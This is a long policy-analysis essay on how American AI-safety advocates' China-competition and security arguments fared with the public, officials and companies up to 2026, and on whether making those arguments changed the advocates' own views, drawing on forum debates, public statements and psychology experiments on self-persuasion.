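- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two statements. One said that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other said that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

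The message about staying ahead, the closest to the competition argument, made little difference to either answer. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. Hawking's article warned of the same catastrophic war but had no such effect, so it is unclear whether people responded to Musk's argument, to Musk himself or to some detail of the wording.

The design probably weakened the measured effect of the competition message. The control group had also just read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured only what the message added for people who already had a race in mind. Americans also already thought fairly highly of Chinese AI. When respondents rated one country's AI research against that of other industrialised countries, 46% of those asked about the US and 52% of those asked about China rated it above average or best in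 the world.

Support for military investment was almost uncorrelated with views on cooperation (−0.05). So people can accept something close to claim 4, that the United States should speed up to keep its lead, without accepting claim 5, that no agreement with Beijing is worth pursuing. However, those who read Musk's warning were more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. Advocates who want people to notice that racing makes agreement harder may have to tell them explicitly.

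It is hard to find direct follow-up experiments from 2025 or 2026 that compare the security-risk argument with the competition argument, or either of them with a plain safety argument. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of text. Four of the packets varied the kind of AI system and whether the text described it in human terms. A fifth, called "Doomsday", contained articles about severe risks to society, to check that one reading session could change opinions at all. None of the packets was about China or national security.

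### From the public to officials

The public may need less persuading than politicians do. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Across the seven countries, people who thought AI very risky were more supportive, but support did not differ between left-wing and right-wing respondents. That result pools very different political systems and could hide a partisan gap among Americans. Still, it contrasts with Leicht's account that Republican politicians had come to associate AI safety with Biden-era regulation. If he is right, advocates chose security arguments to overcome resistance in Congress and the White House that was much weaker among voters, so an experiment on voters will not show whether those arguments worked.

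Officials also hear arguments under different conditions from survey respondents, who read one article and answer straight away. A Senate aide hears from several sides over many months, can ask an expert whether a claim is true, and works for someone who has to think about donors and party leaders. Experiments that leave out the opposing message, which in AI policy was often also about China, therefore probably overstate the effect of any argument.

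### What advocates obtained

Advocates who used security arguments got much of what they wanted from the Biden administration. The October 2022 export controls went further than CSET had recommended, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before releasing them. CSET alumni held influential posts in the White House, and Open Philanthropy helped fund the Horizon Fellowship, which, according to Transformer, placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Access is harder to measure, because most meetings leave no public record.

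Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term, and three days later he signed another that, according to Platformer, effectively ended the testing requirements. Congress has not passed a binding safety law for the most capable models, though the law firm Pillsbury notes that New York and California have passed a series of laws regulating frontier models. But in June 2026 a bipartisan draft in Congress proposed temporarily overriding some state AI laws, and the Justice Department had by then joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

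The gains that survived in Washington mostly restrict Chinese buyers or depend on American companies agreeing to cooperate. This is roughly what we would expect if the competition argument had persuaded officials, since it gives them a reason to hold China back but not to constrain American developers. A simpler explanation is that Chinese chip buyers, unlike American developers, mostly can't lobby Congress.

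### The competition argument in companies' hands

Companies were using the competition argument before CSET existed. At a 2018 Senate hearing on the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his prepared notes, which said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Industry therefore did not get this argument from AI safety advocates, though the advocates may have made it more respectable among people who worried about AI.

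In 2024, companies used the national-security argument against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful AI models for safety before release. A campaign website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing that month, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects similar statements from the ban's supporters. The head of a technology trade group called the ban important in the race against China, and advertisements for it included the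 line "we can't let China get the upper hand". The ban did not become law despite these appeals to competition with China.

OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the government's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, according to Transformer's count. In passages quoted by Abiri, OpenAI warned that state rules could harm American competitiveness and "undermine" national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic called for government testing of models, but it also supported the goal of strengthening "America's dominance" and asked federal agencies to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment. Parts of its submission are hard to tell apart from the requests of companies Anthropic usually disagrees with about regulation.

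By 2025, people were using the competition argument against export controls, the main policy that advocates had won with it. They drew opposite conclusions from DeepSeek's release of its R1 model that January. Amodei argued that export controls mattered more than ever. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, which he thought had hampered American companies with no regard for whether China would do the same. Sacks defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology, and he would rather have Chinese AI systems run on American chips than encourage China to make its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided".

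### Claude Mythos and the return of testing

The security-risk argument won its strongest support in 2026, after officials had a model to examine. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic released as a preview to about 50 companies, was so good at finding ways to exploit software flaws that the government considered it a danger to national security. Platformer reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to let about 70 more companies use it. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was using the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft products. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. All this came a little over a year after Vance's Paris speech. Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the agreements and the executive order that followed are public.

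President Trump signed that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Agencies are to design this as a voluntary arrangement, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

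The competition argument limited what the order could do. A version from May would have given officials 90 days to review new models (eWeek, *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*). Trump postponed a signing ceremony that month because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). When he did sign, the White House's fact sheet presented the order as a way to keep the United States "the global leader in AI innovation" (*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The White House also denied in a post that it was overseeing AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026).

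For advocates who mainly fear misaligned AI, the order is a partial success at best. Its benchmarks measure what a model could do in a cyberattack, but the order has no equivalent test for whether a model might act against its developer's intentions. The Center for AI Policy had warned about this gap in 2025, when "security" replaced "safety". Still, officials with early access to a model for cyber tests could later run other tests on it, and that access was harder to get before Mythos.

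### Answers to proposals for slowing down

Officials were much less receptive to slowing AI development. Vance said that if America paused to work on safety, it might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to adopt AI quickly and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson quote both men as examples of how the idea of a race discourages caution. Hegseth is unusually direct in naming the danger that AI safety advocates worry about most and ranking it below the danger of losing.

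In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on regulating AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that the real threat to AI safety was letting a country other than the United States set the global standard. But the week after the panel, the Wall Street Journal reported that the American and Chinese governments were considering official discussions about AI, with Bessent leading the American side. When Amodei proposed in September that the industry slow its pace, senior members of the administration had already argued that slowing down would help China.

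American talk of a race also made it harder to argue for caution in China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in summer 2025 when the Action Plan came out, which opened by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant there said that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. If many of them had the same experience, the competition argument was weakening possible partners in the agreement that some advocates still want.

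### Separating the words from everything else

The events of 2026 don't show that the security-risk argument works or that the competition argument defeats calls for caution, because several things besides the wording of the arguments also differed. CNAS had warned security officials about AI catastrophes in 2024, and the Trump administration dismissed such worries in 2025. The main change in 2026 was the evidence, since Mythos was a working system that the government could try for itself. The earlier warnings may still have helped officials understand what they saw.

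The proposals also differed in how much they would burden AI companies. Letting the NSA see a model for up to 30 days is a fairly small burden on its developer, while a slowdown would be a large one for the whole industry. The industry can also oppose a slowdown politically. Leading the Future, an election fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour its approach to AI. Officials might have accepted testing and refused a slowdown however advocates had argued for them.

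Advocates choose who hears security arguments, which makes it harder to tell from the record how persuasive those arguments are. They tend to mention China to people they expect to care about China. If those people were already likely to support chip controls, the argument will seem more persuasive than it is. It may also seem less persuasive than it is, if advocates use it only with hostile audiences after other arguments have failed.

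To learn which arguments win support, an advocacy group could send several hundred congressional offices the same proposal for testing AI models, each with a randomly chosen opening page about cyberattacks, competition with China or loss of human control. It could then compare how many offices receiving each version replied, agreed to a meeting or later supported the proposal. Because Congress has only 535 voting members, the experiment might miss small effects, and congressional staff could spoil it by comparing letters. It would also measure only the recipients' responses, so the group would have to survey its own staff to learn whether making the argument had changed their minds.

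## Whether advocates' views moved: insiders' accounts and statements over time

In November 2024, members of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, argued about whether their colleagues in Washington had become hawkish on China. Several knew people in AI policy, so their comments are among the few public accounts of belief drift from anyone close to that work, but they mostly offered impressions and hearsay. Individuals' published statements over the years are easier to check. They are weaker evidence of private belief, but can show whether someone's stated position on racing has changed.

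### The argument on the Forum

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence for this recommendation "threadbare".

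Under Larks's post *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), one Forum commenter said they had cried all day and wrote that "we contributed to this". Another asked which work from the movement had ever argued for an arms race.

The commissioners may not have needed the movement's help. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of them, described a "broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China". Michael Dickens, a Forum member, looked through the list of people who had testified to the commission, and the only organisation he recognised as close to effective altruism was CSET, with two testimonies. After a quick skim, he thought both were vaguely in favour of an arms race but found no passage clearly encouraging one.

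The longer argument took place on *Ben_West's Quick takes* (West, 2021), where Ben West, who had helped moderate the Forum, had published short posts since 2021. West wrote that he used to find it "a bit silly and self important" to avoid discussing AI's power for fear of starting an arms race, because he assumed defence leaders would not listen. He said Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* had changed his mind. Dickens replied that the commission could not have been listening to effective altruists in general, because the overwhelming majority of those working on AI safety thought arms races were bad.

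Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed. He had heard, mostly through rumours, that a substantial part of the policy community around Open Philanthropy had been quite hawkish for many years. He thought there was about a 50% chance that this was true, and asked senior people to state their positions.

He had the impression that people had mostly adopted the opinion "after spending a bunch of time in DC". He thought this might be because being pro-China was very damaging for anyone working in governance, and because it was especially hard to tell people in Washington both that AI will be very powerful and that there is no urgency to beat China to it. "But I am not sure," he added. He also granted that there were respectable arguments for beating China, but said most of them assumed that alignment would be fairly easy, which he thought was very wrong.

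Habryka described a change in people but proposed social pressure as the cause, which could lead them to misrepresent their views (preference falsification) or could shift their actual beliefs without any self-persuasion. He also did not separate people who changed their minds in Washington from people who went there because they already thought this way. His two comments are slightly at odds, because if the policy community had been hawkish for many years by 2024, most of the change must have come early, before the years of repeated argument that were supposed to have caused it.

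### What other members remembered

A commenter called Dicentra remembered CSET differently, saying that it was known for strongly opposing escalation with China and that its early research showed Chinese AI was less advanced than people in Washington believed. Effective altruists worked on that research partly because they thought false fears among security officials were making an arms race more likely. This account fits Matheny's 2020 statement to Congress that the United States led the world in AI by most measures.

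Habryka replied that CSET's work on export controls was a central example of hawkishness, because everything he had read gave its main purpose as beating China in AI capabilities. Dicentra conceded that the controls were harder to classify. Some supporters had liked that the controls set China back without directly advancing American AI. Dicentra, using Habryka's phrase, described these people as trying to establish "overwhelming dominance over China", but not by investing heavily in AI. Of the five claims, they accepted claims 2 and 3, that denying chips lowers risk and that the United States should keep a lead, but not claim 4, that it should speed up. Habryka considered this position hawkish and Dicentra did not, so they disagreed partly about what the word meant.

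A member called AGB gave the reply that was hardest to reconcile with the idea that views had drifted. AGB remembered "we need to beat China" arguments as much more popular in the movement two to four years earlier, thought this had been the mainstream position just before ChatGPT appeared, and doubted that an overwhelming majority rejected it even in 2024. West said this did not match his experience, perhaps because he spent more time with people who were very pessimistic about AI.

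AGB could point to something Scott Alexander wrote in August 2022. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has a large following among people worried about AI, explained why the movement was not trying to slow AI companies down through regulation. "The biggest problem is China," he wrote, because American rules would not bind Chinese developers. He asked whether readers would rather see superintelligence come from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. When he told people in AI policy that an agreement with China sounded really hard, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point. If his recollection is representative, people in AI policy were more hopeful about an agreement with Beijing in 2022 than he was.

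If AGB is right, Habryka could have seen a real gap between the views of people in Washington and everyone else's, even if nobody in Washington had changed their mind. Suppose that in 2021 most members, inside and outside Washington, wanted to beat China, and that after ChatGPT those outside became more worried about misaligned AI and turned against racing, while policy staff kept their old view. By 2024 it would look as if the policy staff had changed their views.

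### How someone could reach the racing position by argument

Dickens also argued that pushing for an arms race is wrong even if there is only a 5% chance that alignment is hard. Habryka agreed, but said the policy people he had in mind would answer that a superintelligent AI that faithfully served China's values would be about as bad as one that escaped human control. On that view, a 5% risk of misalignment is worth taking if it avoids a greater than 5% chance that China builds superintelligence first.

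Suppose racing adds five percentage points to the chance of losing control of AI and takes ten points off the chance that the Chinese government ends up in charge of superintelligence. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing reduces the total chance of disaster by five points. But if the Chinese outcome is only a tenth as bad, racing adds five points of risk and removes the equivalent of only one. Dickens thought the Chinese outcome was obviously much less bad than losing control, since China's values presumably include humans existing and having mostly good experiences. Habryka said the opposite opinion was fairly common among effective altruists in AI policy.

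An advocate could come to support racing by growing more optimistic about alignment or more pessimistic about the Chinese government, and could have good or bad reasons for either change. Interviewers would learn more by asking about those two beliefs separately than by asking only whether America should race.

None of the commenters cited a poll. A survey of the movement might not have helped much unless it reported policy staff separately, because too few members work in Washington. If 40 of 1,000 respondents worked on federal policy and 20 of them came to accept claim 4, overall support for it would rise by two percentage points, less than the usual margin of error for a sample that size.

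### Dario Amodei, 2023 to 2026

Amodei is not a Washington advocate, and he runs Anthropic, which benefits when the US government restricts Chinese competitors. But he has written about China often enough that readers can follow his stated views over more than three years.

Time reported in 2023 that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Two months later, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should secure the supply chain for AI, including chips and chip-making equipment, to maintain its lead.

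Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is mostly about what AI could do for medicine, the economy and peace. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he says he had wanted to give people "something inspiring to fight for". But the 2024 essay also included a strategy for dealing with autocracies, in which a coalition of democracies would gain the advantage by securing its supply chain, scaling up AI quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. Scaling up quickly to stay ahead is close to claim 4.

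Amodei's position changed little in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek. By his own account, he had made the case for stronger chip controls a few weeks earlier, and he thought many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership were greatly overstated. He told ChinaTalk soon afterwards that he had written the essay because people new to the subject misunderstood the release. They were surprised at how cheap the model was, although the cost of AI had been falling all along. He did not describe the release as having changed his own thinking.

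Anthropic acted on these views later that year. In his Senate testimony, Chhabra said that in September 2025 the company stopped serving firms anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in restricted regions such as China. This is slightly better evidence of conviction than an essay because turning away customers costs the company money, but it also pleases officials in Washington.

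Safety-minded readers disliked the direction of Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and fears that superintelligence could kill everyone, agreed with Amodei about export controls. But in *On The Adolescence of Technology* he objected to the essay's "aggressively adversarial framing" and thought Amodei had essentially affirmed his commitment to racing, on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. That June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for AI. The Decoder described the cooperation he proposed as mainly an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to wall itself off from autocracies, and called this "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

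In September, Amodei reversed his position on speed. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He said his view had changed in the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer.

His position on China had not changed. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists his requests to policymakers, which included chip restrictions and a crackdown on smuggling and unauthorised distillation. He wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", nearly the same words Jake Sullivan had used in 2022. As Kumari (2026) explains in *AI slow down*, he accepts that the size of this lead limits how much democracies can slow down among themselves. The last of his three steps is global coordination.

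Amodei therefore accepted claims 2 and 3 throughout, and on claim 4 he moved away from racing after years of making the competition argument. Belief drift predicts the opposite. But his support for slowing down may depend on how far ahead he thinks America is. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that Western companies could slow down without losing their dominance while China is so far behind. If the gap closed, Amodei could return to his 2024 position without changing his mind about anything else.

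Alberto reports that some readers saw the essay as a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock-market listing, while others thought its plan went nowhere near far enough. He also reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Amodei also warns, in the essay where he makes that claim, that AI could escape human control. Bauschard asks why, if AI becomes that powerful, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. Someone might hold on to such a weakly supported belief because he had repeated it for years, but there are many other possible reasons.

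Writing in 2026 about Anthropic's early days, Amodei says he and his co-founders had always faced a dilemma, because building AI too fast is reckless and not building it "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". They may well have seen it that way in 2021, but his memory may have shifted along with his opinions.

### Dan Hendrycks and Helen Toner

As director of the Center for AI Safety, Dan Hendrycks is much closer to a Washington advocate than Amodei is. The extinction statement his organisation published in 2023 named no adversary, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is almost entirely about rivalry between great powers. He wrote it with Eric Schmidt, former chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The change in vocabulary alone would suggest that Hendrycks had become a hawk.

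Yet the three men argued against a Manhattan Project for AI, four months after the congressional commission had asked for one. They reasoned that an open bid for superintelligence by one country would be destabilising, because its rivals would have strong grounds to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks had adopted the language of deterrence to argue against claim 4, which shows that an advocate can change his argument without changing his conclusion. His case is less useful as evidence about his private beliefs, because all three men had to agree on the text, and the other two came from defence and industry.

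Toner is a better test of Habryka's account because she helped found CSET in 2019 and has worked on AI policy in Washington ever since. If working there makes people hawkish, she has been there long enough to be affected. She wrote against claims of an AI arms race in 2018 and again in 2023. Habryka said in the Forum argument that he had seen much of her writing against hawkishness and was grateful for it.

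In September 2025, when she was leading CSET, Toner told Wiblin in an interview that she was "perfectly happy to say that we're competing with China on AI". But she thought "race" was misleading because it implies a finish line and that coming second is worthless. She thought AI might turn out that way if the first system able to improve itself gained a permanent lead. She found it at least as plausible that AI systems would keep improving and spread through many uses, without anyone ever winning. She was concerned that people who assume a winner-take-all race will take risks that seem obviously worthwhile but may not be.

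Her view of export controls was close to the one in CSET's first papers. She still thought there had been a sound strategic case for controlling chip-making equipment, which is a real chokepoint. But she thought policy had then mistakenly shifted towards controlling the chips, and that officials had implemented the equipment controls badly. She also said there had been very little agreement on what the controls were for. "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington agreed on, so they could support anything that hurt China without agreeing on its purpose.

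Toner was pessimistic about talks with Beijing but not opposed to them. She said the two governments were barely talking. American diplomats remembered a 2015 agreement in which China promised to stop stealing companies' trade secrets, and the general view was that the theft resumed within months. At the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent people who specialized in handling Americans and knew almost nothing about AI. After six years of hearing such stories, Toner concluded that the groundwork for an agreement did not yet exist, rather than that no agreement was worth pursuing.

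Judging by this interview, six years in Washington had not moved Toner towards claim 4 or claim 5. One exception does not refute Habryka, who said only that people had *mostly* changed, and Toner may have been unusually secure because she was well known and ran her own institution. She was also speaking on an effective altruist podcast whose listeners are largely sympathetic to this position. A junior analyst whose job depends on a good relationship with a congressional committee has much more reason than Toner did to go along with the views of the people around them.

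### Critics and campaigners who held their positions

Others in the debate have broadly stayed on the same side. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause on training the largest models in March 2023, later organised an open letter for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed it. Mowshowitz has continued to support chip controls while objecting to racing. The campaign group Pause AI mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign.

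These people are a weak comparison group for the Washington advocates. Most of them did not spend years telling officials that America must stay ahead, but they also differed from the advocates from the beginning. Someone who is certain that superintelligence would kill everyone has little reason to care who builds it, and is unlikely to take a job writing briefs on competition with China. Their consistency may come from the strength of their original views rather than from having avoided the competition argument.

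Alexander's account is more informative because he has long taken rivalry with China seriously and is a blogger, not a lobbyist. In late 2025 he published *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and that proposed safety rules would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. With the rules, the best American model might be about 9.8 times as large as the best Chinese one, instead of ten times. Selling China advanced chips, by contrast, could cut the American advantage to about two to one. He wrote that AI safety supporters "actually want to win the race with China", because anyone who understands superintelligence will not want dictators to have it.

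He had expressed much the same fear of Chinese superintelligence in 2022, though a reader who first saw that hawkish-sounding sentence in 2025 might think his views had shifted. His tone had changed more than his opinion, partly because he was answering people who accuse AI safety of helping China. He says in a footnote that he accepted the idea of a race "as a given" for the purposes of the post.

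### The 2026 calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signatories. The number of signatories soon reached 1,224, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

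The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, which was less than the headlines suggested. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the political climate. That summer the government had suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks under export controls and had made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. People working under unpredictable restrictions have a practical reason to want agreed rules, whatever they think about China.

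The letter is evidence against one version of lasting drift, in which people who have argued for years that America must stay ahead can no longer imagine doing anything else. Amodei had made that argument as prominently as anyone, but he still signed a request for international tools to slow AI down, and less than two months later he proposed using them. In March 2025, Altman's company had cited China in support of all its proposals to the government. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. If the competition argument had changed what these men believed, the change did not last through a summer of alarming progress in AI.

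But the letter is poor evidence about the people Habryka describes. The signatories work for AI companies, mostly as engineers and researchers, and few of them have tried to persuade Senate staff. Signing alongside a thousand colleagues and one's own chief executive also takes little courage. The letter is also compatible with most hawkish beliefs. Someone could accept the first four of the five claims, including that the US should speed up AI development for now, and still want tools for an international slowdown in case they are needed. Only someone who thinks no agreement with Beijing is worth pursuing would have a clear reason not to sign.

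People involved in Washington debates have since begun to work out how a slowdown might happen. ChinaTalk lists Leicht, who questioned the turn to security in 2025 and is now at the Carnegie Endowment, among those who have described how the United States might pace its AI development. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He concludes that Washington should be ready to make a threat, which he calls throttling, to bring about a mutual deal, the kind of agreement that hawks think is not worth pursuing.

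The new debate partly tests Habryka's explanation. If Washington advocates kept quiet about their doubts because speaking up would have hurt them, many should start to do so now that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have made it more respectable to talk about slowing down. If they really came to believe that the country must race, they should keep opposing a slowdown even when their allies support one. The test will take time because speaking up can still hurt them. President Trump answered Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins", and advocates who want a hearing from his officials still have a reason to agree.

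## Laboratory experiments on arguing for a position

Since the 1950s, psychologists have run experiments to test whether arguing for a position changes the arguer's beliefs. They randomly assign some people to argue for a position, then compare their opinions with those of people who did something else. This gets closer to an answer than an advocate's published record, which cannot show what she would have come to believe without making the competition argument. Psychologists have proposed several ways in which arguing might change the arguer, and these lead to different predictions about an advocate who thinks racing is dangerous but, to get a meeting with Senate staff, tells them that America must stay ahead.

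### Thinking up the arguments

Someone who has to argue for a position must come up with reasons for it, and may find some of them convincing. In 1954, Janis and King had people improvise a speech in favour of a view they disagreed with. According to Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, the speakers' private opinions moved towards the view they had argued for, and moved further than those of people who only listened to the speech or who read out a prepared text and concentrated on their delivery. Janis and King thought the improvisers had convinced themselves by rehearsing the case and inventing new arguments, but their evidence for this was not conclusive.

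Expecting to argue for a position may be enough to change someone's opinion. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, asked 50 students whether a college education should be general or specialised for a particular career. He told them to expect to write essays for one side, which he had picked arbitrarily. They first judged whether ten short arguments, five for each side, were valid. They then gave their opinions on a scale from 0 to 20, where higher scores favoured specialised education, and the experiment ended without any essays.

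Among students who initially preferred general education, those who expected to argue for specialised education averaged 10.15, those who expected to defend their own side averaged 6.87, and a control group who expected to write nothing averaged 7.57. Among students who initially preferred specialised education, those who expected to argue the other side averaged 13.10, close to their control group's 13.32. Each group had only 10 to 15 essay writers, so the difference in how the two camps responded could be due to chance.

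The students' judgements of the ten arguments suggest how their opinions changed. Control students tended to accept arguments for their own side and reject the others. Those who expected to argue against their own view accepted about equal numbers from each side. Greenwald concluded that preparing to argue the opposite case makes people more open-minded. He warned that this might apply only to new information, because people already have replies to arguments they know well.

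If this explanation is right, the advocate in Washington will probably change her mind to some extent. Knowing that she is making the argument for tactical reasons would not prevent this, since Greenwald's students knew that their side was arbitrary. Most of the change should come when she first collects reasons why China must not lead, because by her hundredth meeting she is no longer finding new ones. She will probably change her mind less if she only reads out a colleague's talking points. Some of the change might be reasonable, because she may have dismissed good arguments about China before she had to use them.

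### Cognitive dissonance

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when two of their thoughts conflict, such as "I think this is false" and "I told someone it was true". Leon Festinger, who proposed the theory in 1957, argued that people sometimes relieve the discomfort by changing the belief. A good outside reason for making the statement also relieves it, so they can keep the belief.

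Festinger and James Carlsmith wrote that total dissonance depends on the ratio D / (D + C), where D is the combined weight of the thoughts that conflict with the statement and C is the combined weight of the reasons that justify it. If D is 4, the ratio is 0.8 with a weak justification (C = 1) and 0.2 with a strong one (C = 16). The theory therefore predicts that people will change their opinions more when they have less reason to say something they don't believe.

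To test this, the researchers had 71 male students at Stanford spend an hour on deliberately boring tasks, such as repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of spools. The experimenter then told some of them that his usual assistant was unavailable and offered them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, a young woman secretly working for him, that the tasks had been fun. A control group had no such conversation. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group each student was in asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5.

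On average, the $1 group rated the tasks +1.35, the $20 group −0.05 and the control group −0.45. So only the students with a weak reason for lying came to see the tasks as clearly more enjoyable. To check whether the $1 students had simply argued harder, the researchers had two raters score recordings of the conversations without knowing how much each student had received. The $20 students scored slightly higher.

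Festinger and Carlsmith left 11 students out of the analysis, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some had refused the money, and two in the $1 group had told the woman the truth. People who resist the task may also be the least likely to change their opinions, so excluding more of them from one group could have exaggerated the difference. Only 20 students remained in each group, so a few people could have affected the result.

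An advocate who uses the competition argument strategically resembles a student paid $20. The argument gets her a hearing, and she thinks the policy she is asking for could help prevent a catastrophe. Dissonance theory predicts that her beliefs will change little while she has such good reasons for making the argument. A researcher who casually tells a journalist that America must win, with nothing to gain from it, is more like a student paid $1. The advocate could also come to resemble the student paid $1 if years of access produce no useful policy, because her justification would weaken after she had already made the argument many times in public.

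### Self-perception

In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem argued that discomfort was not needed to explain the change, because people often infer their own opinions as an observer would, from what they see themselves do. A student who praised a task for $1 may conclude that he must have liked it, while one who received $20 can easily attribute his praise to the money. Bem described the Stanford experiment to other students and asked them to guess a participant's real opinion. They guessed that someone paid $1 liked the tasks more than someone paid $20, although they had told no lie themselves and so had no dissonance to relieve.

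Self-perception theory also predicts little change in an advocate who remembers exactly why she adopted the competition argument. It predicts more change in people who had no clear opinion about China to begin with. A 23-year-old analyst whose first job is writing about chip controls may have little besides her own work from which to judge what she believes. After writing forty briefs on keeping ahead of China, she could reasonably infer that she cares a great deal about it, and she might not experience this as a change of mind.

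### Adjusting the message to the listener

The experiments on audience tuning mostly measure memory. In 1978, Higgins and Rholes asked people to read an essay about a man called Donald and describe him, without using his name, to a listener who had to work out who he was. The speakers adjusted their descriptions to suit whether they believed the listener liked or disliked Donald. Later, their own memories of him had shifted in the same direction. Psychologists call this the "saying-is-believing" effect.

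Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) point out that the effect disappeared in the 1978 study when people expected to give a description but never gave one. In Greenwald's experiment, expecting to argue was enough, but the two results are compatible because he had given his students new arguments to judge while they waited.

Gerald Echterhoff led a second group of experiments, reported in *How Communication Goals Determine When Audience Tuning Biases Memory* (2008), which compared speakers who wanted to reach a shared view with their listener and speakers who had another aim, such as earning money or being entertaining. Both groups adjusted their descriptions to suit their listener, but memories shifted more among those who wanted a shared view. The difference depended on how much they trusted the listener's view.

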